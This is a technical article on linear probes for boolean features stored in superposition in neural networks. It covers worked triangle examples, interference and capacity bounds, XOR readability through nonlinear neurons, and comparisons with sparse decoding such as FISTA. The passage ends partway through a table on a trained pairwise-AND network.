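# Linear probes for boolean features in superposition, and how probe design changes what they find

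## What boolean features, superposition and linear probes are

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers use to find out whether a property of the input shows up inside a neural network. The probe takes the numbers that the network has computed partway through, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold and no otherwise. Researchers have used probes to look for the sentiment of a film review, the gender of a noun and the truth of a statement. The method takes little compute, and a probe that gets nearly all new examples right suggests that the property is present. It is harder to tell what else a high score implies about the network, partly because of how networks store information.

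### Activations as sums of directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, produces one such list of 4,096 numbers at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one).

The picture behind linear probing is that this arrow is a sum of simpler arrows. A boolean feature is a property of the input that is either present (1) or absent (0), such as "the text is in French". Its feature direction is the vector that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write the whole sum as

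a = Φb

where a is the activation vector, Φ (phi) is a matrix with one column for each feature direction, and b is a list of m zeros and ones, one for each feature. At most k of the entries in b are ones for any single input. Multiplying Φ by b simply picks out the columns of the features that are present and adds them up.

Real activations fit this equation only roughly. Features can vary by degree, but b only marks them as present or absent, and some features do not lie along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions such as the days of the week, which two language models arrange around a circle.

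A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions by training very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were often present, but stored more than two, along overlapping directions, when the features were rare. Storing more features than dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal, is called superposition. It causes interference, which is the part of a probe's reading that comes from features other than its target. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

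### A probe on three features in two dimensions

A linear probe has one weight for each activation. Its score is w·a + c, where w·a (the dot product) is the sum of every activation times its weight and c is a constant. The probe answers "present" when the score exceeds a threshold. Put Φb in place of a, write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the columns of Φ, and the weighted sum comes apart feature by feature:

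w·a = (w·φ₁)b₁ + (w·φ₂)b₂ + … + (w·φₘ)bₘ

If the probe is for feature 1, the first term is the signal and the remaining terms are interference. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to w contributes nothing.

The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. The directions are φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The probe for feature 1 uses φ₁ as its weights, so w = (1, 0), with c = 0. The readings below are calculated from these values, not measured in a network.

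| Features present | Activations a | Reading w·a |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

If at most one feature is present at a time (k = 1), any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right answer on every input. If two can be present together (k = 2), interference halves some of the readings for feature 1, so the threshold has to be between 0 and 0.5. A probe with a threshold of 0.25 still makes no mistakes. If all three can be present (k = 3), their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder of any kind can tell these two inputs apart. These cases differ only in how many features can be present together, since the network and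 the probe stay the same. The next section covers capacity bounds, which describe how far this scales with thousands of features and dimensions.

All three directions in the example have the same length, but in a real network the lengths differ, and a longer direction moves the activations further when its feature switches on. Salience is how much the activations vary along a feature's direction. A feature that is present in a fraction p of inputs, with a direction of length ℓ, contributes a variance of p(1 − p)ℓ² along that direction. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the contribution, and a feature present in half of all inputs contributes about 25 times as much as an equally long one present in 1% of them. A highly salient direction may still be irrelevant to the question being studied. Emneby, Yocum and Allen studied a layer of Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), and the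 probe that worked best for changing the model's guess at a person's birth year gave little weight to the most variable direction, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction.

### Four cases and a straight line

Two boolean features have four possible combinations, which form the corners of a square: (0, 0) when neither is present, (1, 0) when only the first is, (0, 1) when only the second is, and (1, 1) when both are. A linear probe on this square is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For OR (at least one present), the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 separates (0, 0) from the other three corners. For AND (both present), the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 separates (1, 1) from the other three.

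XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is present. Its "yes" corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at opposite ends of one diagonal of the square, and its "no" corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are at opposite ends of the other. The diagonals cross, so no line can separate the two pairs. This also follows from the scores, because those at (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, as do those at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe for XOR would need both scores in one pair to be above the threshold and both in the other to be below it, which would make the sums unequal. The course notes *The XOR Problem* count 14 of the 16 boolean functions of two inputs as separable by a line; the exceptions are XOR and its negation. A line can classify at most three of XOR's four corners correctly, which is 75% accuracy if the four cases are equally common.

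The same argument holds for activations with thousands of dimensions. If every other feature is fixed, the four cases sit at a₀, a₀ + φ₁, a₀ + φ₂ and a₀ + φ₁ + φ₂, where a₀ is the contribution from the rest of the input. These points form a parallelogram, and the sums of its opposite corners are still equal, so extra dimensions alone do not make XOR linearly separable. For numbers that are 0 or 1, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ is AND, and a sum of the two feature directions has no such term. If the activations also vary along a direction outside the plane when both features are present, the fourth corner moves out of the plane and a linear probe can separate XOR. Language models must represent something like this product, since linear probes can recover XORs of unrelated features from their activations.

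A derived feature is a boolean function, such as XOR, of basic features, which are those the network represents in their own right. The person who labels the data may not know which features are basic. Lee and colleagues retell an example from a network that models the board game Othello. Linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes at one layer told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. The network evidently represents ownership as the basic feature, even though colour looks more basic to a human.

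### Readable and used

A feature is usually called "linearly represented" if there is some direction along which every input with the feature scores higher than every input without it. Hänni and colleagues call this the weak sense. They prove that two features can each meet this definition while no linear probe can separate their AND, even after the activations pass through another layer of neurons, because the gap between "present" and "absent" scores can be arbitrarily small. Under their stricter definition, a linear probe's output must be within some small ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every input. When two features meet this definition, a further layer can make their AND linearly separable.

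Even the strict definition doesn't specify what the network does with the feature. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the network uses the feature, a researcher has to change the activations along the feature's direction and check whether the output changes as expected for that feature.

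Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They then ranked the directions by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 directions in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give just two or three. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for 16 random ones. On statements not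 used for the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, about 12% against 8.5%, so the directions that only the probe weighted heavily also affected the answer. For this one probe on one model, the directions the probe relied on were still a poor guide to which ones drove the answer.

### Three kinds of sparsity, three uses of a norm

Two words in this subject each have several meanings, so a claim such as "sparsity helps" is hard to judge without knowing which meaning the writer intends.

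Input sparsity is how few features are active in any one input, the k of the equation above. It is a property of the data and of how the network encodes them. Weight sparsity is how few of the probe's weights are non-zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applies such sparse probes to language models. One kind of sparsity can change while the other stays the same. In the triangle example, the probe for feature 1 has a single non-zero weight, while the equivalent probe for feature 2 has two, −0.5 and 0.87. The inputs are equally sparse in both cases, but feature 1 lies along an axis, so its probe needs only one weight.

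People also call a dataset "sparse" when it has few positive examples of the target. If 20 of 10,000 features are active in a typical input, the average feature is present in 0.2% of inputs, and a probe that always predicts "absent" for that feature is 99.8% accurate. Researchers often avoid this problem by building a test set in which half the examples are positive. This fixes the shortage of positives, but k stays roughly the same, so the other features still interfere.

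A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, so it matters which list it is applied to. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. L0 counts the non-zero entries, and people usually call it a norm although it isn't strictly one.

The network's training loss is calculated from the network's own errors. Elhage and colleagues square each error, so their loss exponent is 2. Some researchers use 4 instead and call the result an L4 loss. An error of 0.5 adds 25 times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 when errors are squared, and 625 times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. A higher exponent therefore pushes training away from a few large errors and towards many small ones. The choice of exponent shapes Φ before anyone fits a probe.

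To apply a weight penalty, the researcher fits the probe's weights w by minimising the probe's errors plus a multiple of the size of w, measured by L2 (in practice the sum of squares), L1 or L0. The network is no longer changing by then, so the penalty can only affect which direction the probe picks, not the activations.

The remaining use is measuring recovery error, where the list holds the gaps between the probe's readings and the true zeros and ones. Hänni and colleagues bound the worst gap on any input. A common alternative takes the L2 size of the gaps across all features and averages it over inputs, so a large but rare gap may barely affect the result. Recovery error can also change while accuracy stays the same. In the triangle with k = 2, the probe w = (1, 0) is off by 1 when features 2 and 3 are both present, since it reads −1 where the truth is 0. Shrinking the weights to (2/3,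 0), setting c to 1/3 and moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the worst gap to 1/3 without changing the probe's yes-or-no answer on any input.

### The question

Even when a probe scores well, its design can greatly change which direction it finds. Emneby and colleagues fitted two probes for birth year to the same 8,000 sets of Llama-2-7B activations, one with an L2 weight penalty and one without. For comparison, they searched directly for the direction whose alteration best shifted the model's predicted decade of birth. The probe without the penalty fitted the birth years more closely but pointed 84.7 degrees away from that direction, while the probe with the penalty pointed 26.3 degrees away. The comparison somewhat favors the penalized probe, because they chose the penalty's strength by its effect on the model's output. Birth year is also a number rather than a boolean feature.

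## How well a linear probe can read one feature among many

Thousands of features can share the same activations. How accurately any linear probe can read one of them depends mostly on how many are active at once, and on whether the probe has to work for every combination of active features or only for most.

### Interference as a sum of small overlaps

The triangle of three features in a plane had large overlaps between directions, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that each feature direction is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and that the probe for feature 1 uses φ₁ as its weights. The probe's overlap with another feature, φ₁·φⱼ, is positive as often as negative, so it averages zero. Its average square is 1/d, because the squared overlaps of φ₁ with any d mutually orthogonal unit vectors sum to 1, and by symmetry each has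 the same average.

Suppose k features are active. If the probe's feature is not one of them, the interference is the sum of k such overlaps. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the probe's output is about 0 with a standard deviation of √(k/d). If the probe's feature is active, the output is about 1, with slightly less spread because only k − 1 other features interfere.

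A sum of many small overlaps roughly follows a normal distribution, so we can use that distribution to calculate the error rates. The figures below come from this calculation for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with a threshold of 0.5, not from measurements of a network.

| | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the interference | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above 0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
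| Inactive features read as active, per input | 0.003 | about 560 |
| Active features read as inactive, per input | under 0.000001 | 5.6 |

With 10 active features, running all 10,000 probes produces a false alarm on about one input in 350. With 100 active features, the probes find 94 of them but also report about 560 inactive ones, so only one report in seven is correct. Raising the threshold to about 1.18 cuts the false alarms to one per input, but the probes then miss 71 of the 100 active features.

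A single probe gives a much better result on the same network. At k = 100, it is wrong on about 6% of inputs whether its feature is present or absent, so it scores about 94% on a test set with equal numbers of both. The same error rate across 9,900 absent features produces the 560 false alarms.

### How much better weights can help

The best weights for a probe do not always point along its feature's direction, so in general a probe's weights are not an estimate of that direction. A probe must have low overlap with the other features' directions, and pointing along its own feature is only one way to get that. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, construct an extreme case in which each probe is almost orthogonal to the feature it reads, while all the features point in almost the same direction. They add one long shared vector to every feature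 direction and a different long vector to every probe. The readings stay accurate because these two vectors are nearly orthogonal. If all the feature and probe vectors must have lengths close to 1, each probe has to line up with its feature.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the limit on what better weights can achieve. They scale each probe so that it reads 1 for its own feature, and then ask how small the average squared overlap with the other features can be. For m features in d dimensions, no set of linear probes can bring it below

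(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

In the triangle this is 1/4, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.5, so the probes there are already as good as possible. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for probes that use the features' own directions. At k = 100 the improvement would reduce false alarms from 560 to about 470.

This limit is an average, and a single feature can do much better. Borobia and colleagues assign each feature a leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the space it has to itself. The leverages sum to d, so an even split in the example gives each feature 0.1. The smallest possible total of squared overlaps for a feature with leverage h is 1/h − 1. A feature with h = 1 therefore has no interference, and the leverages of the other features sum to d − 1. A network could keep one important feature perfectly readable in this way while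 the average feature is hard to read.

Borobia and colleagues measured how even the split is in 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of a language model. The best achievable average was between 0.6% and 20% above the limit, whereas random matrices of the same shapes came within 0.05% of it. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model also stayed within 0.7%, so the unevenness comes from what the model has learned. The effect is still modest, because if the features switch on independently, even a 20% excess raises the standard deviation of the interference by only about 10%, and √(k/d) remains a fair guide to the average.

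### Separable features and ε-linear features

Hänni and colleagues give a weak and a strict definition of linear representation. A feature is weakly represented, or linearly separable, if some linear probe always gives a higher reading when the feature is present than when it is absent. It is ε-linearly represented if some linear probe's readings are always within ε of the feature's true value. When there are more features than dimensions, probes can still classify every feature correctly, even though their readings cannot all be exact.

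The difference matters once another layer uses the readings. In one of Hänni and colleagues' examples, the activations fill a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1. One feature is present when the first coordinate is above 0, and the other when the second coordinate is. A linear probe can classify each feature perfectly, but two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A layer of neurons can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so it cannot compute the AND of these features cleanly, with an output of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A small disturbance near a boundary can also flip a probe's answer.

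Hänni and colleagues also claim that this example proves no such layer can make the AND separable. This seems to be wrong, because three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is above 0 exactly when both features are present. However, the layer cannot create a gap between the readings for inputs with both features and the readings for all other inputs.

ε-linear features already have this gap. Suppose a neuron receives the readings r₁ and r₂ of two such features, and outputs r₁ + r₂ − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is within 2ε of 1 when both features are present, and at most 2ε otherwise. The next layer can use that output in the same way, but the error has doubled, so a deep network needs some way to reduce the error between layers. Hänni and colleagues design layers that do this.

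In the 10,000-feature example with k = 10, almost every yes-or-no answer is right, but the largest error among the 10,000 readings on a typical input is about 0.4. The AND neuron could be off by nearly 0.8 for an unlucky pair of features.

### Every input, or almost every input

Published bounds on the number of dimensions needed for linear reading appear to disagree. Some grow with k² and others with k, a hundredfold difference at k = 100.

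Garg and colleagues set the stricter requirement that one arrangement of feature directions and one set of probes must keep every reading within ε of the truth on every input with at most k active features. They show that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. If every overlap between directions is below ε/k, any k overlaps add up to less than ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The random construction needs about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions.

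They also prove that no other arrangement can avoid most of this requirement, because any arrangement needs at least a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions. The proof uses an m × m table of the overlap between every probe and every feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, but the table has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. With a rank that low, the entries off the diagonal cannot all be close to zero. Garg and colleagues apply this to every subset of about m/4k features and find an interfering pair in each. A theorem about the number of edges in a graph then implies that, for some probe, at least 2k features interfere by more than ε/k each. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, so an input with k such features active produces an error larger than ε.

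The same lower bound holds when the features are boolean and each probe's output only has to fall on the right side of that probe's threshold. Adding a constant to the probe, or passing its output through a strictly increasing function, doesn't change how the bound grows.

For 10,000 features, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 15,000 dimensions, more than the number of features. Yet 1,000 dimensions produced a false alarm on only one input in 350. The results are compatible because the worst inputs are so rare. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ten that overlap most with a given probe each overlap with it by about 0.107. An input with exactly those ten features active gives a reading of about 1.07, which wrongly indicates that the target feature is present. Every probe has such an input, but there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features from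 10,000, so a random input will almost never be one of the bad ones.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for the more common case. The set of active features is fixed first, the directions are then drawn at random, and each probe uses its feature's own direction. Leaving out noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

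d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

With the same numbers and δ = 1%, this comes to about 1,160 dimensions. Requiring success on every set of k features means dividing δ by the number of possible sets. That adds roughly k·ln(m/k) to the logarithm, which is then multiplied by the k in front, so the k² factor returns. The two results therefore describe the same geometry with different success requirements.

Vompa checked the calculation in simulations with up to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 features in total and 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination. The failure rate approached the normal approximation's prediction as failures became rarer. Like the calculation, the simulations used random directions, and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative. The main weakness is the assumption that a feature's direction is unrelated to which features it occurs with. Vompa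 gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. A probe for Christmas would then read partly positive on texts about December, which are common.

### Decoding all the features together

A linear probe reads its feature without determining which other features are present. Nonlinear sparse decoding estimates all the features together, so it can subtract the contribution of each one it finds, but it needs the dictionary Φ, the matrix of all the feature directions.

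One method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest L1 norm among all those that reproduce the observed activations. When features 1 and 2 are present in the triangle, the probe for feature 1 reads 0.5. The three directions sum to zero, so the lists that reproduce these activations are (1, 1, 0) plus any multiple of (1, 1, 1). If negative values are ruled out, the list with the smallest norm is (1, 1, 0) itself, so basis pursuit recovers both features exactly.

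FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves a version that tolerates small mismatches. For each input it looks for the list h that minimises

½‖a − Φh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first part is half the squared mismatch with the activations and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. It starts from a guess, compares the activations that the guess would produce with the real ones, corrects every entry of h together and shrinks them all towards zero. It usually repeats this a hundred times or more. A feature that looks active early on can drop out once others account for the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is faster because it replaces the search with a single pass through a trained encoder.

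Classical results show that basis pursuit can exactly recover every list with at most k non-zero entries from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues' bounds for linear probes also cover every such input, but there the number of dimensions grows roughly with k² instead of k.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding. Both estimates come from the growth formulas, using natural logarithms and setting the unknown constants to one. The table applies the same method to the other bounds.

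| What the decoder must do | Growth formula | Value with constants set to one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, every sparse input (sufficient) | k² log m | 138,000 |
| Linear, every sparse input (necessary) | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 |
| Linear, a fixed set of active features, with high probability (sufficient) | k log m | 1,380 |
| Nonlinear, every sparse input (sufficient) | k log(m/k) | 920 |

Treated this way, linear decoding of typical inputs also fits into 4,096 dimensions if we ignore the constants, but they are large enough to matter. With an ε of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, Vompa's full formula gives about 15,300 dimensions instead of 1,380. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' own simulations, the constant for nonlinear decoding is about 2, which would double the estimate of 920 dimensions.

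The √(k/d) calculation doesn't need the unknown constants, but it assumes random directions of equal length. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.156. A threshold of 0.5 then produces about 690 false alarms per input among a million features. A threshold of 0.75 produces fewer than one, but the probes miss about 5 of the 100 active features. So 4,096 dimensions may be far too few to guarantee correct readings on every input, yet enough for linear probes that are right most of the time.

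### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue against probes mainly by testing them on new combinations of familiar features. They generated synthetic data from random feature directions and gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1. In the training data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, while examples without feature 1 could contain any of the others. In the test data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the second half, which had appeared in training only when feature 1 was absent.

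The triangle shows how this can mislead a probe even when the features are boolean. If the training data contain every input with at most two active features except the pair of features 1 and 3, the line with the widest gap between the two classes has weights (0.87, 0.5). On the training data, its output is 0.87 whenever feature 1 is present and 0 or less whenever it is absent, so a threshold of 0.43 makes no mistakes. On the missing pair, however, its output is 0 and the probe misses feature 1, because feature 3 lowers the output by as much as feature 1 raises it. The original probe, with weights (1, 0), classifies all these inputs correctly, including the missing pair, but its gap on the training data is only 0.5. If the missing pair is added to the training data, (1, 0) has the widest gap and the fit finds it.

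In the synthetic experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by how well a classifier trained on its output handled the new combinations. FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97% at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned from the data, FISTA scored 92% for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a setting with 100 features, 47 dimensions and 10 active features, FISTA scored 88% and the linear probe 68% when there were at least 1,000 training examples. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe, and in the 100-feature setting they did worse.

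The autoencoders did poorly mainly because of their dictionary. Replacing their encoder with FISTA while keeping their learned directions did not consistently improve results. With 5,000 features, the autoencoder limited to the ten strongest features chose the correct ones only about 3% of the time. Ordinary dictionary learning also failed at that size, and FISTA with a learned dictionary did worse than the linear probe. The 97% score shows that the information is in the activations, but nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model.

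### When only one feature matters

In these experiments, the linear probe had a harder task than detecting whether a boolean feature is present. Feature 1 was active in every test example, and the probe had to decide whether the feature's strength was above 0.5. Strengths of 0.49 and 0.51 require opposite answers, so even slight interference can cause an error near the threshold. The 100-feature setting was also very crowded. The √(k/d) rule gives an interference of 0.46, about three times the value for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

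Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that linear readouts can detect one labelled feature well even when they recover the full set of features poorly. They fitted a readout for every feature and measured its correlation with the feature's true strength. With 10,000 features, the average correlation fell to 0.07. On new combinations of features, the readout for the labelled feature had an AUC of about 0.93, meaning that a random positive example scored above a random negative one about 93% of the time. In a separate test with 1,000 features, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 as more features became active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider the high AUC misleading because the readouts fail to recover the other features. That objection is fair if the goal is to list everything the network represents, but the AUC is the more relevant measure for someone who wants only one labelled feature.

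The methods perform almost equally well on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared them on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model from EleutherAI, and Gemma-2-2B from Google. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
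| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

FISTA scores 0.17 percentage points higher than the linear probe on both models. On Gemma-2-2B it scored higher on six of the eight datasets, and on Pythia-70M its lead is about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score. In all of these tests, the training and test examples came from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so their evidence that probes fail on new combinations comes entirely from synthetic data.

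## How the XOR of two features becomes linearly readable

A linear probe cannot read the XOR of two features from a network that only adds feature directions together, because the four combinations of feature values form a parallelogram with the two XOR-true cases at opposite corners. The XOR becomes linearly readable once some neuron's response to both features is not the sum of its responses to each. Almost any nonlinear response is enough, so a probe can read an XOR even if the network does not use it.

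### One neuron is enough

Many neurons apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For two boolean features x₁ and x₂, the AND neuron from the previous section computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). XOR is x₁ + x₂ minus twice the AND, so

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Features present | x₁ + x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | XOR |
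|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR of two boolean features a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 can read XOR from activations that contain a, b and their AND. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to the activations it received, so a and b stay available alongside the output of a neuron that computes their AND.

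The neuron does not have to compute AND. Suppose that some direction in the activations carries a quantity g that depends on the two features, and write g₁₀ for its value when only the first is present, and so on. Its departure from a plain sum is

δ = g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀

If δ is zero, g is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant, so it adds nothing new. Otherwise, a probe can recover the AND of x₁ and x₂ by subtracting the additive part of g and dividing the remainder by δ. All 16 boolean functions of two features are weighted sums of x₁, x₂, their AND and a constant, so the probe can then read all of them. For example, a neuron that computes OR has δ = −1, and a probe can read XOR from it as 2·OR − x₁ − x₂.

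The size of δ determines how well this works, because the probe's weight on g is −2/δ. With δ = 1, a disturbance of 0.05 in g moves the XOR reading by 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the same disturbance moves it by 1, which is enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". In a real network δ will rarely be exactly zero, so the useful measure is its size relative to the interference.

The XOR of two features stays linearly unreadable after a layer if no neuron in that layer receives both features. With the rest of the input fixed, each neuron's output then depends on at most one of the two features, so every weighted sum of these outputs has δ = 0 and the four cases stay on a parallelogram.

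### All the pairs from a few neurons

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* describes the task of computing the AND of every pair in one layer with as few neurons as possible. Its example is a vision model that detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top".

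Hänni and colleagues solve the task by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Each connection exists with probability p and has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. To read the AND of two inputs, a probe averages the neurons connected to both. These neurons all output at least 1 when both inputs are active. When only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless its subset includes another active input, so with k active inputs in total, the average false reading is (k − 1)p.

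For k = 3 and p = 0.1, this gives 0.2 when one of the pair is active and 1.1 when both are. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, only about ten would connect to both features in a given pair, so the averages would be noisy. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of neurons, so that about log⁴m neurons connect to both features in each pair. The error is then proportional to log⁴m/√d, so reaching an error of ε requires about log⁸m/ε² neurons.

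This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it starts much higher. Even with ε set to 1, the formula gives about 200,000 neurons for 100 inputs, which have only 4,950 pairs, if we use natural logarithms and set the unknown constant to 1. The number of neurons drops below the number of pairs at around 10,000 inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer must also handle the interference from reading them, and the required number of neurons grows roughly with √m.

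The constant of −1 makes a neuron output zero when only one of its inputs is active, so this layer outputs ANDs but not the features themselves. A probe for XOR would also need the layer's input, which is available in a transformer.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias terms also makes every pairwise AND linearly readable, provided the layer is wide enough and the inputs are sparse. The probe gives a positive weight to neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign, and an equal negative weight to the rest. When only one of the two inputs is active, both groups have the same average output, so their contributions to the probe cancel. When both are active, the same-sign group has a higher average output because weights of opposite sign partly cancel. If no other input is active, the averages are 0.80 times the standard deviation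 of the weights for the same-sign group and 0.33 times for the other. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

Single features are readable from the same random layer, so their XOR is too. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may be why probes find XORs in language models.

### What the network must pay for

Thousands of XORs can be readable without the network having set aside capacity for each. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit that helps to show why. They consider a network that has to output a particular list of pairwise ANDs. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the list. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify each output, or about 19,000 bits for 1,000 outputs.

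In general, the weights need at least a constant times m′ log m′ bits, even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs below one half. A layer with n inputs and n outputs has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). With base-2 logarithms and constants set to one, a layer of 4,096 neurons could compute at most about 1.4 million ANDs.

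Adler and Shavit also design a network that nearly reaches this limit, using about √m′ log m′ neurons. The guarantee covers inputs with only two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by about k·2ᵏ·log m, so the design quickly becomes impractical as k grows. The sharpest lower bound requires the outputs to have a fixed order.

The sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with the limit, even though its neuron count grows only with a power of log m. Its inputs and outputs are not in superposition, so it has a separate set of readout weights for each pair, and these weights contain the missing information. The weights of an interpretability researcher's probe do the same. The researcher chooses the pair and fits the weights, and the network stores nothing about that pair in particular. Adler and Shavit's bound therefore limits how many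 ANDs a network can compute and pass on to its next layer, but does little to limit how many a probe could find.

### A layer trained on every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the pairwise-AND task to see which solution it would find. The standard version had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons, with a linear readout that predicted the AND of every pair. On any input, only three of the 4,950 pairs have both members active and 291 have one, so Newgas weighted the errors to make the groups of pairs with two, one and no active members count equally. The training also used weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero.

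Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron in the trained network had a sizeable weight on every input. These weights took just two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The inputs that got each value looked randomly chosen. The same pattern appeared at almost every layer size, with more noise in smaller layers. Even with more neurons than pairs, the network did not dedicate a neuron to each pair.

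For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on those inputs. The table gives each class's output for the four combinations of input values, with a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs active. These outputs follow directly from the weights and match those in Newgas's original post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*.

| Class | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Share of neurons | Neither | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both |
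|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
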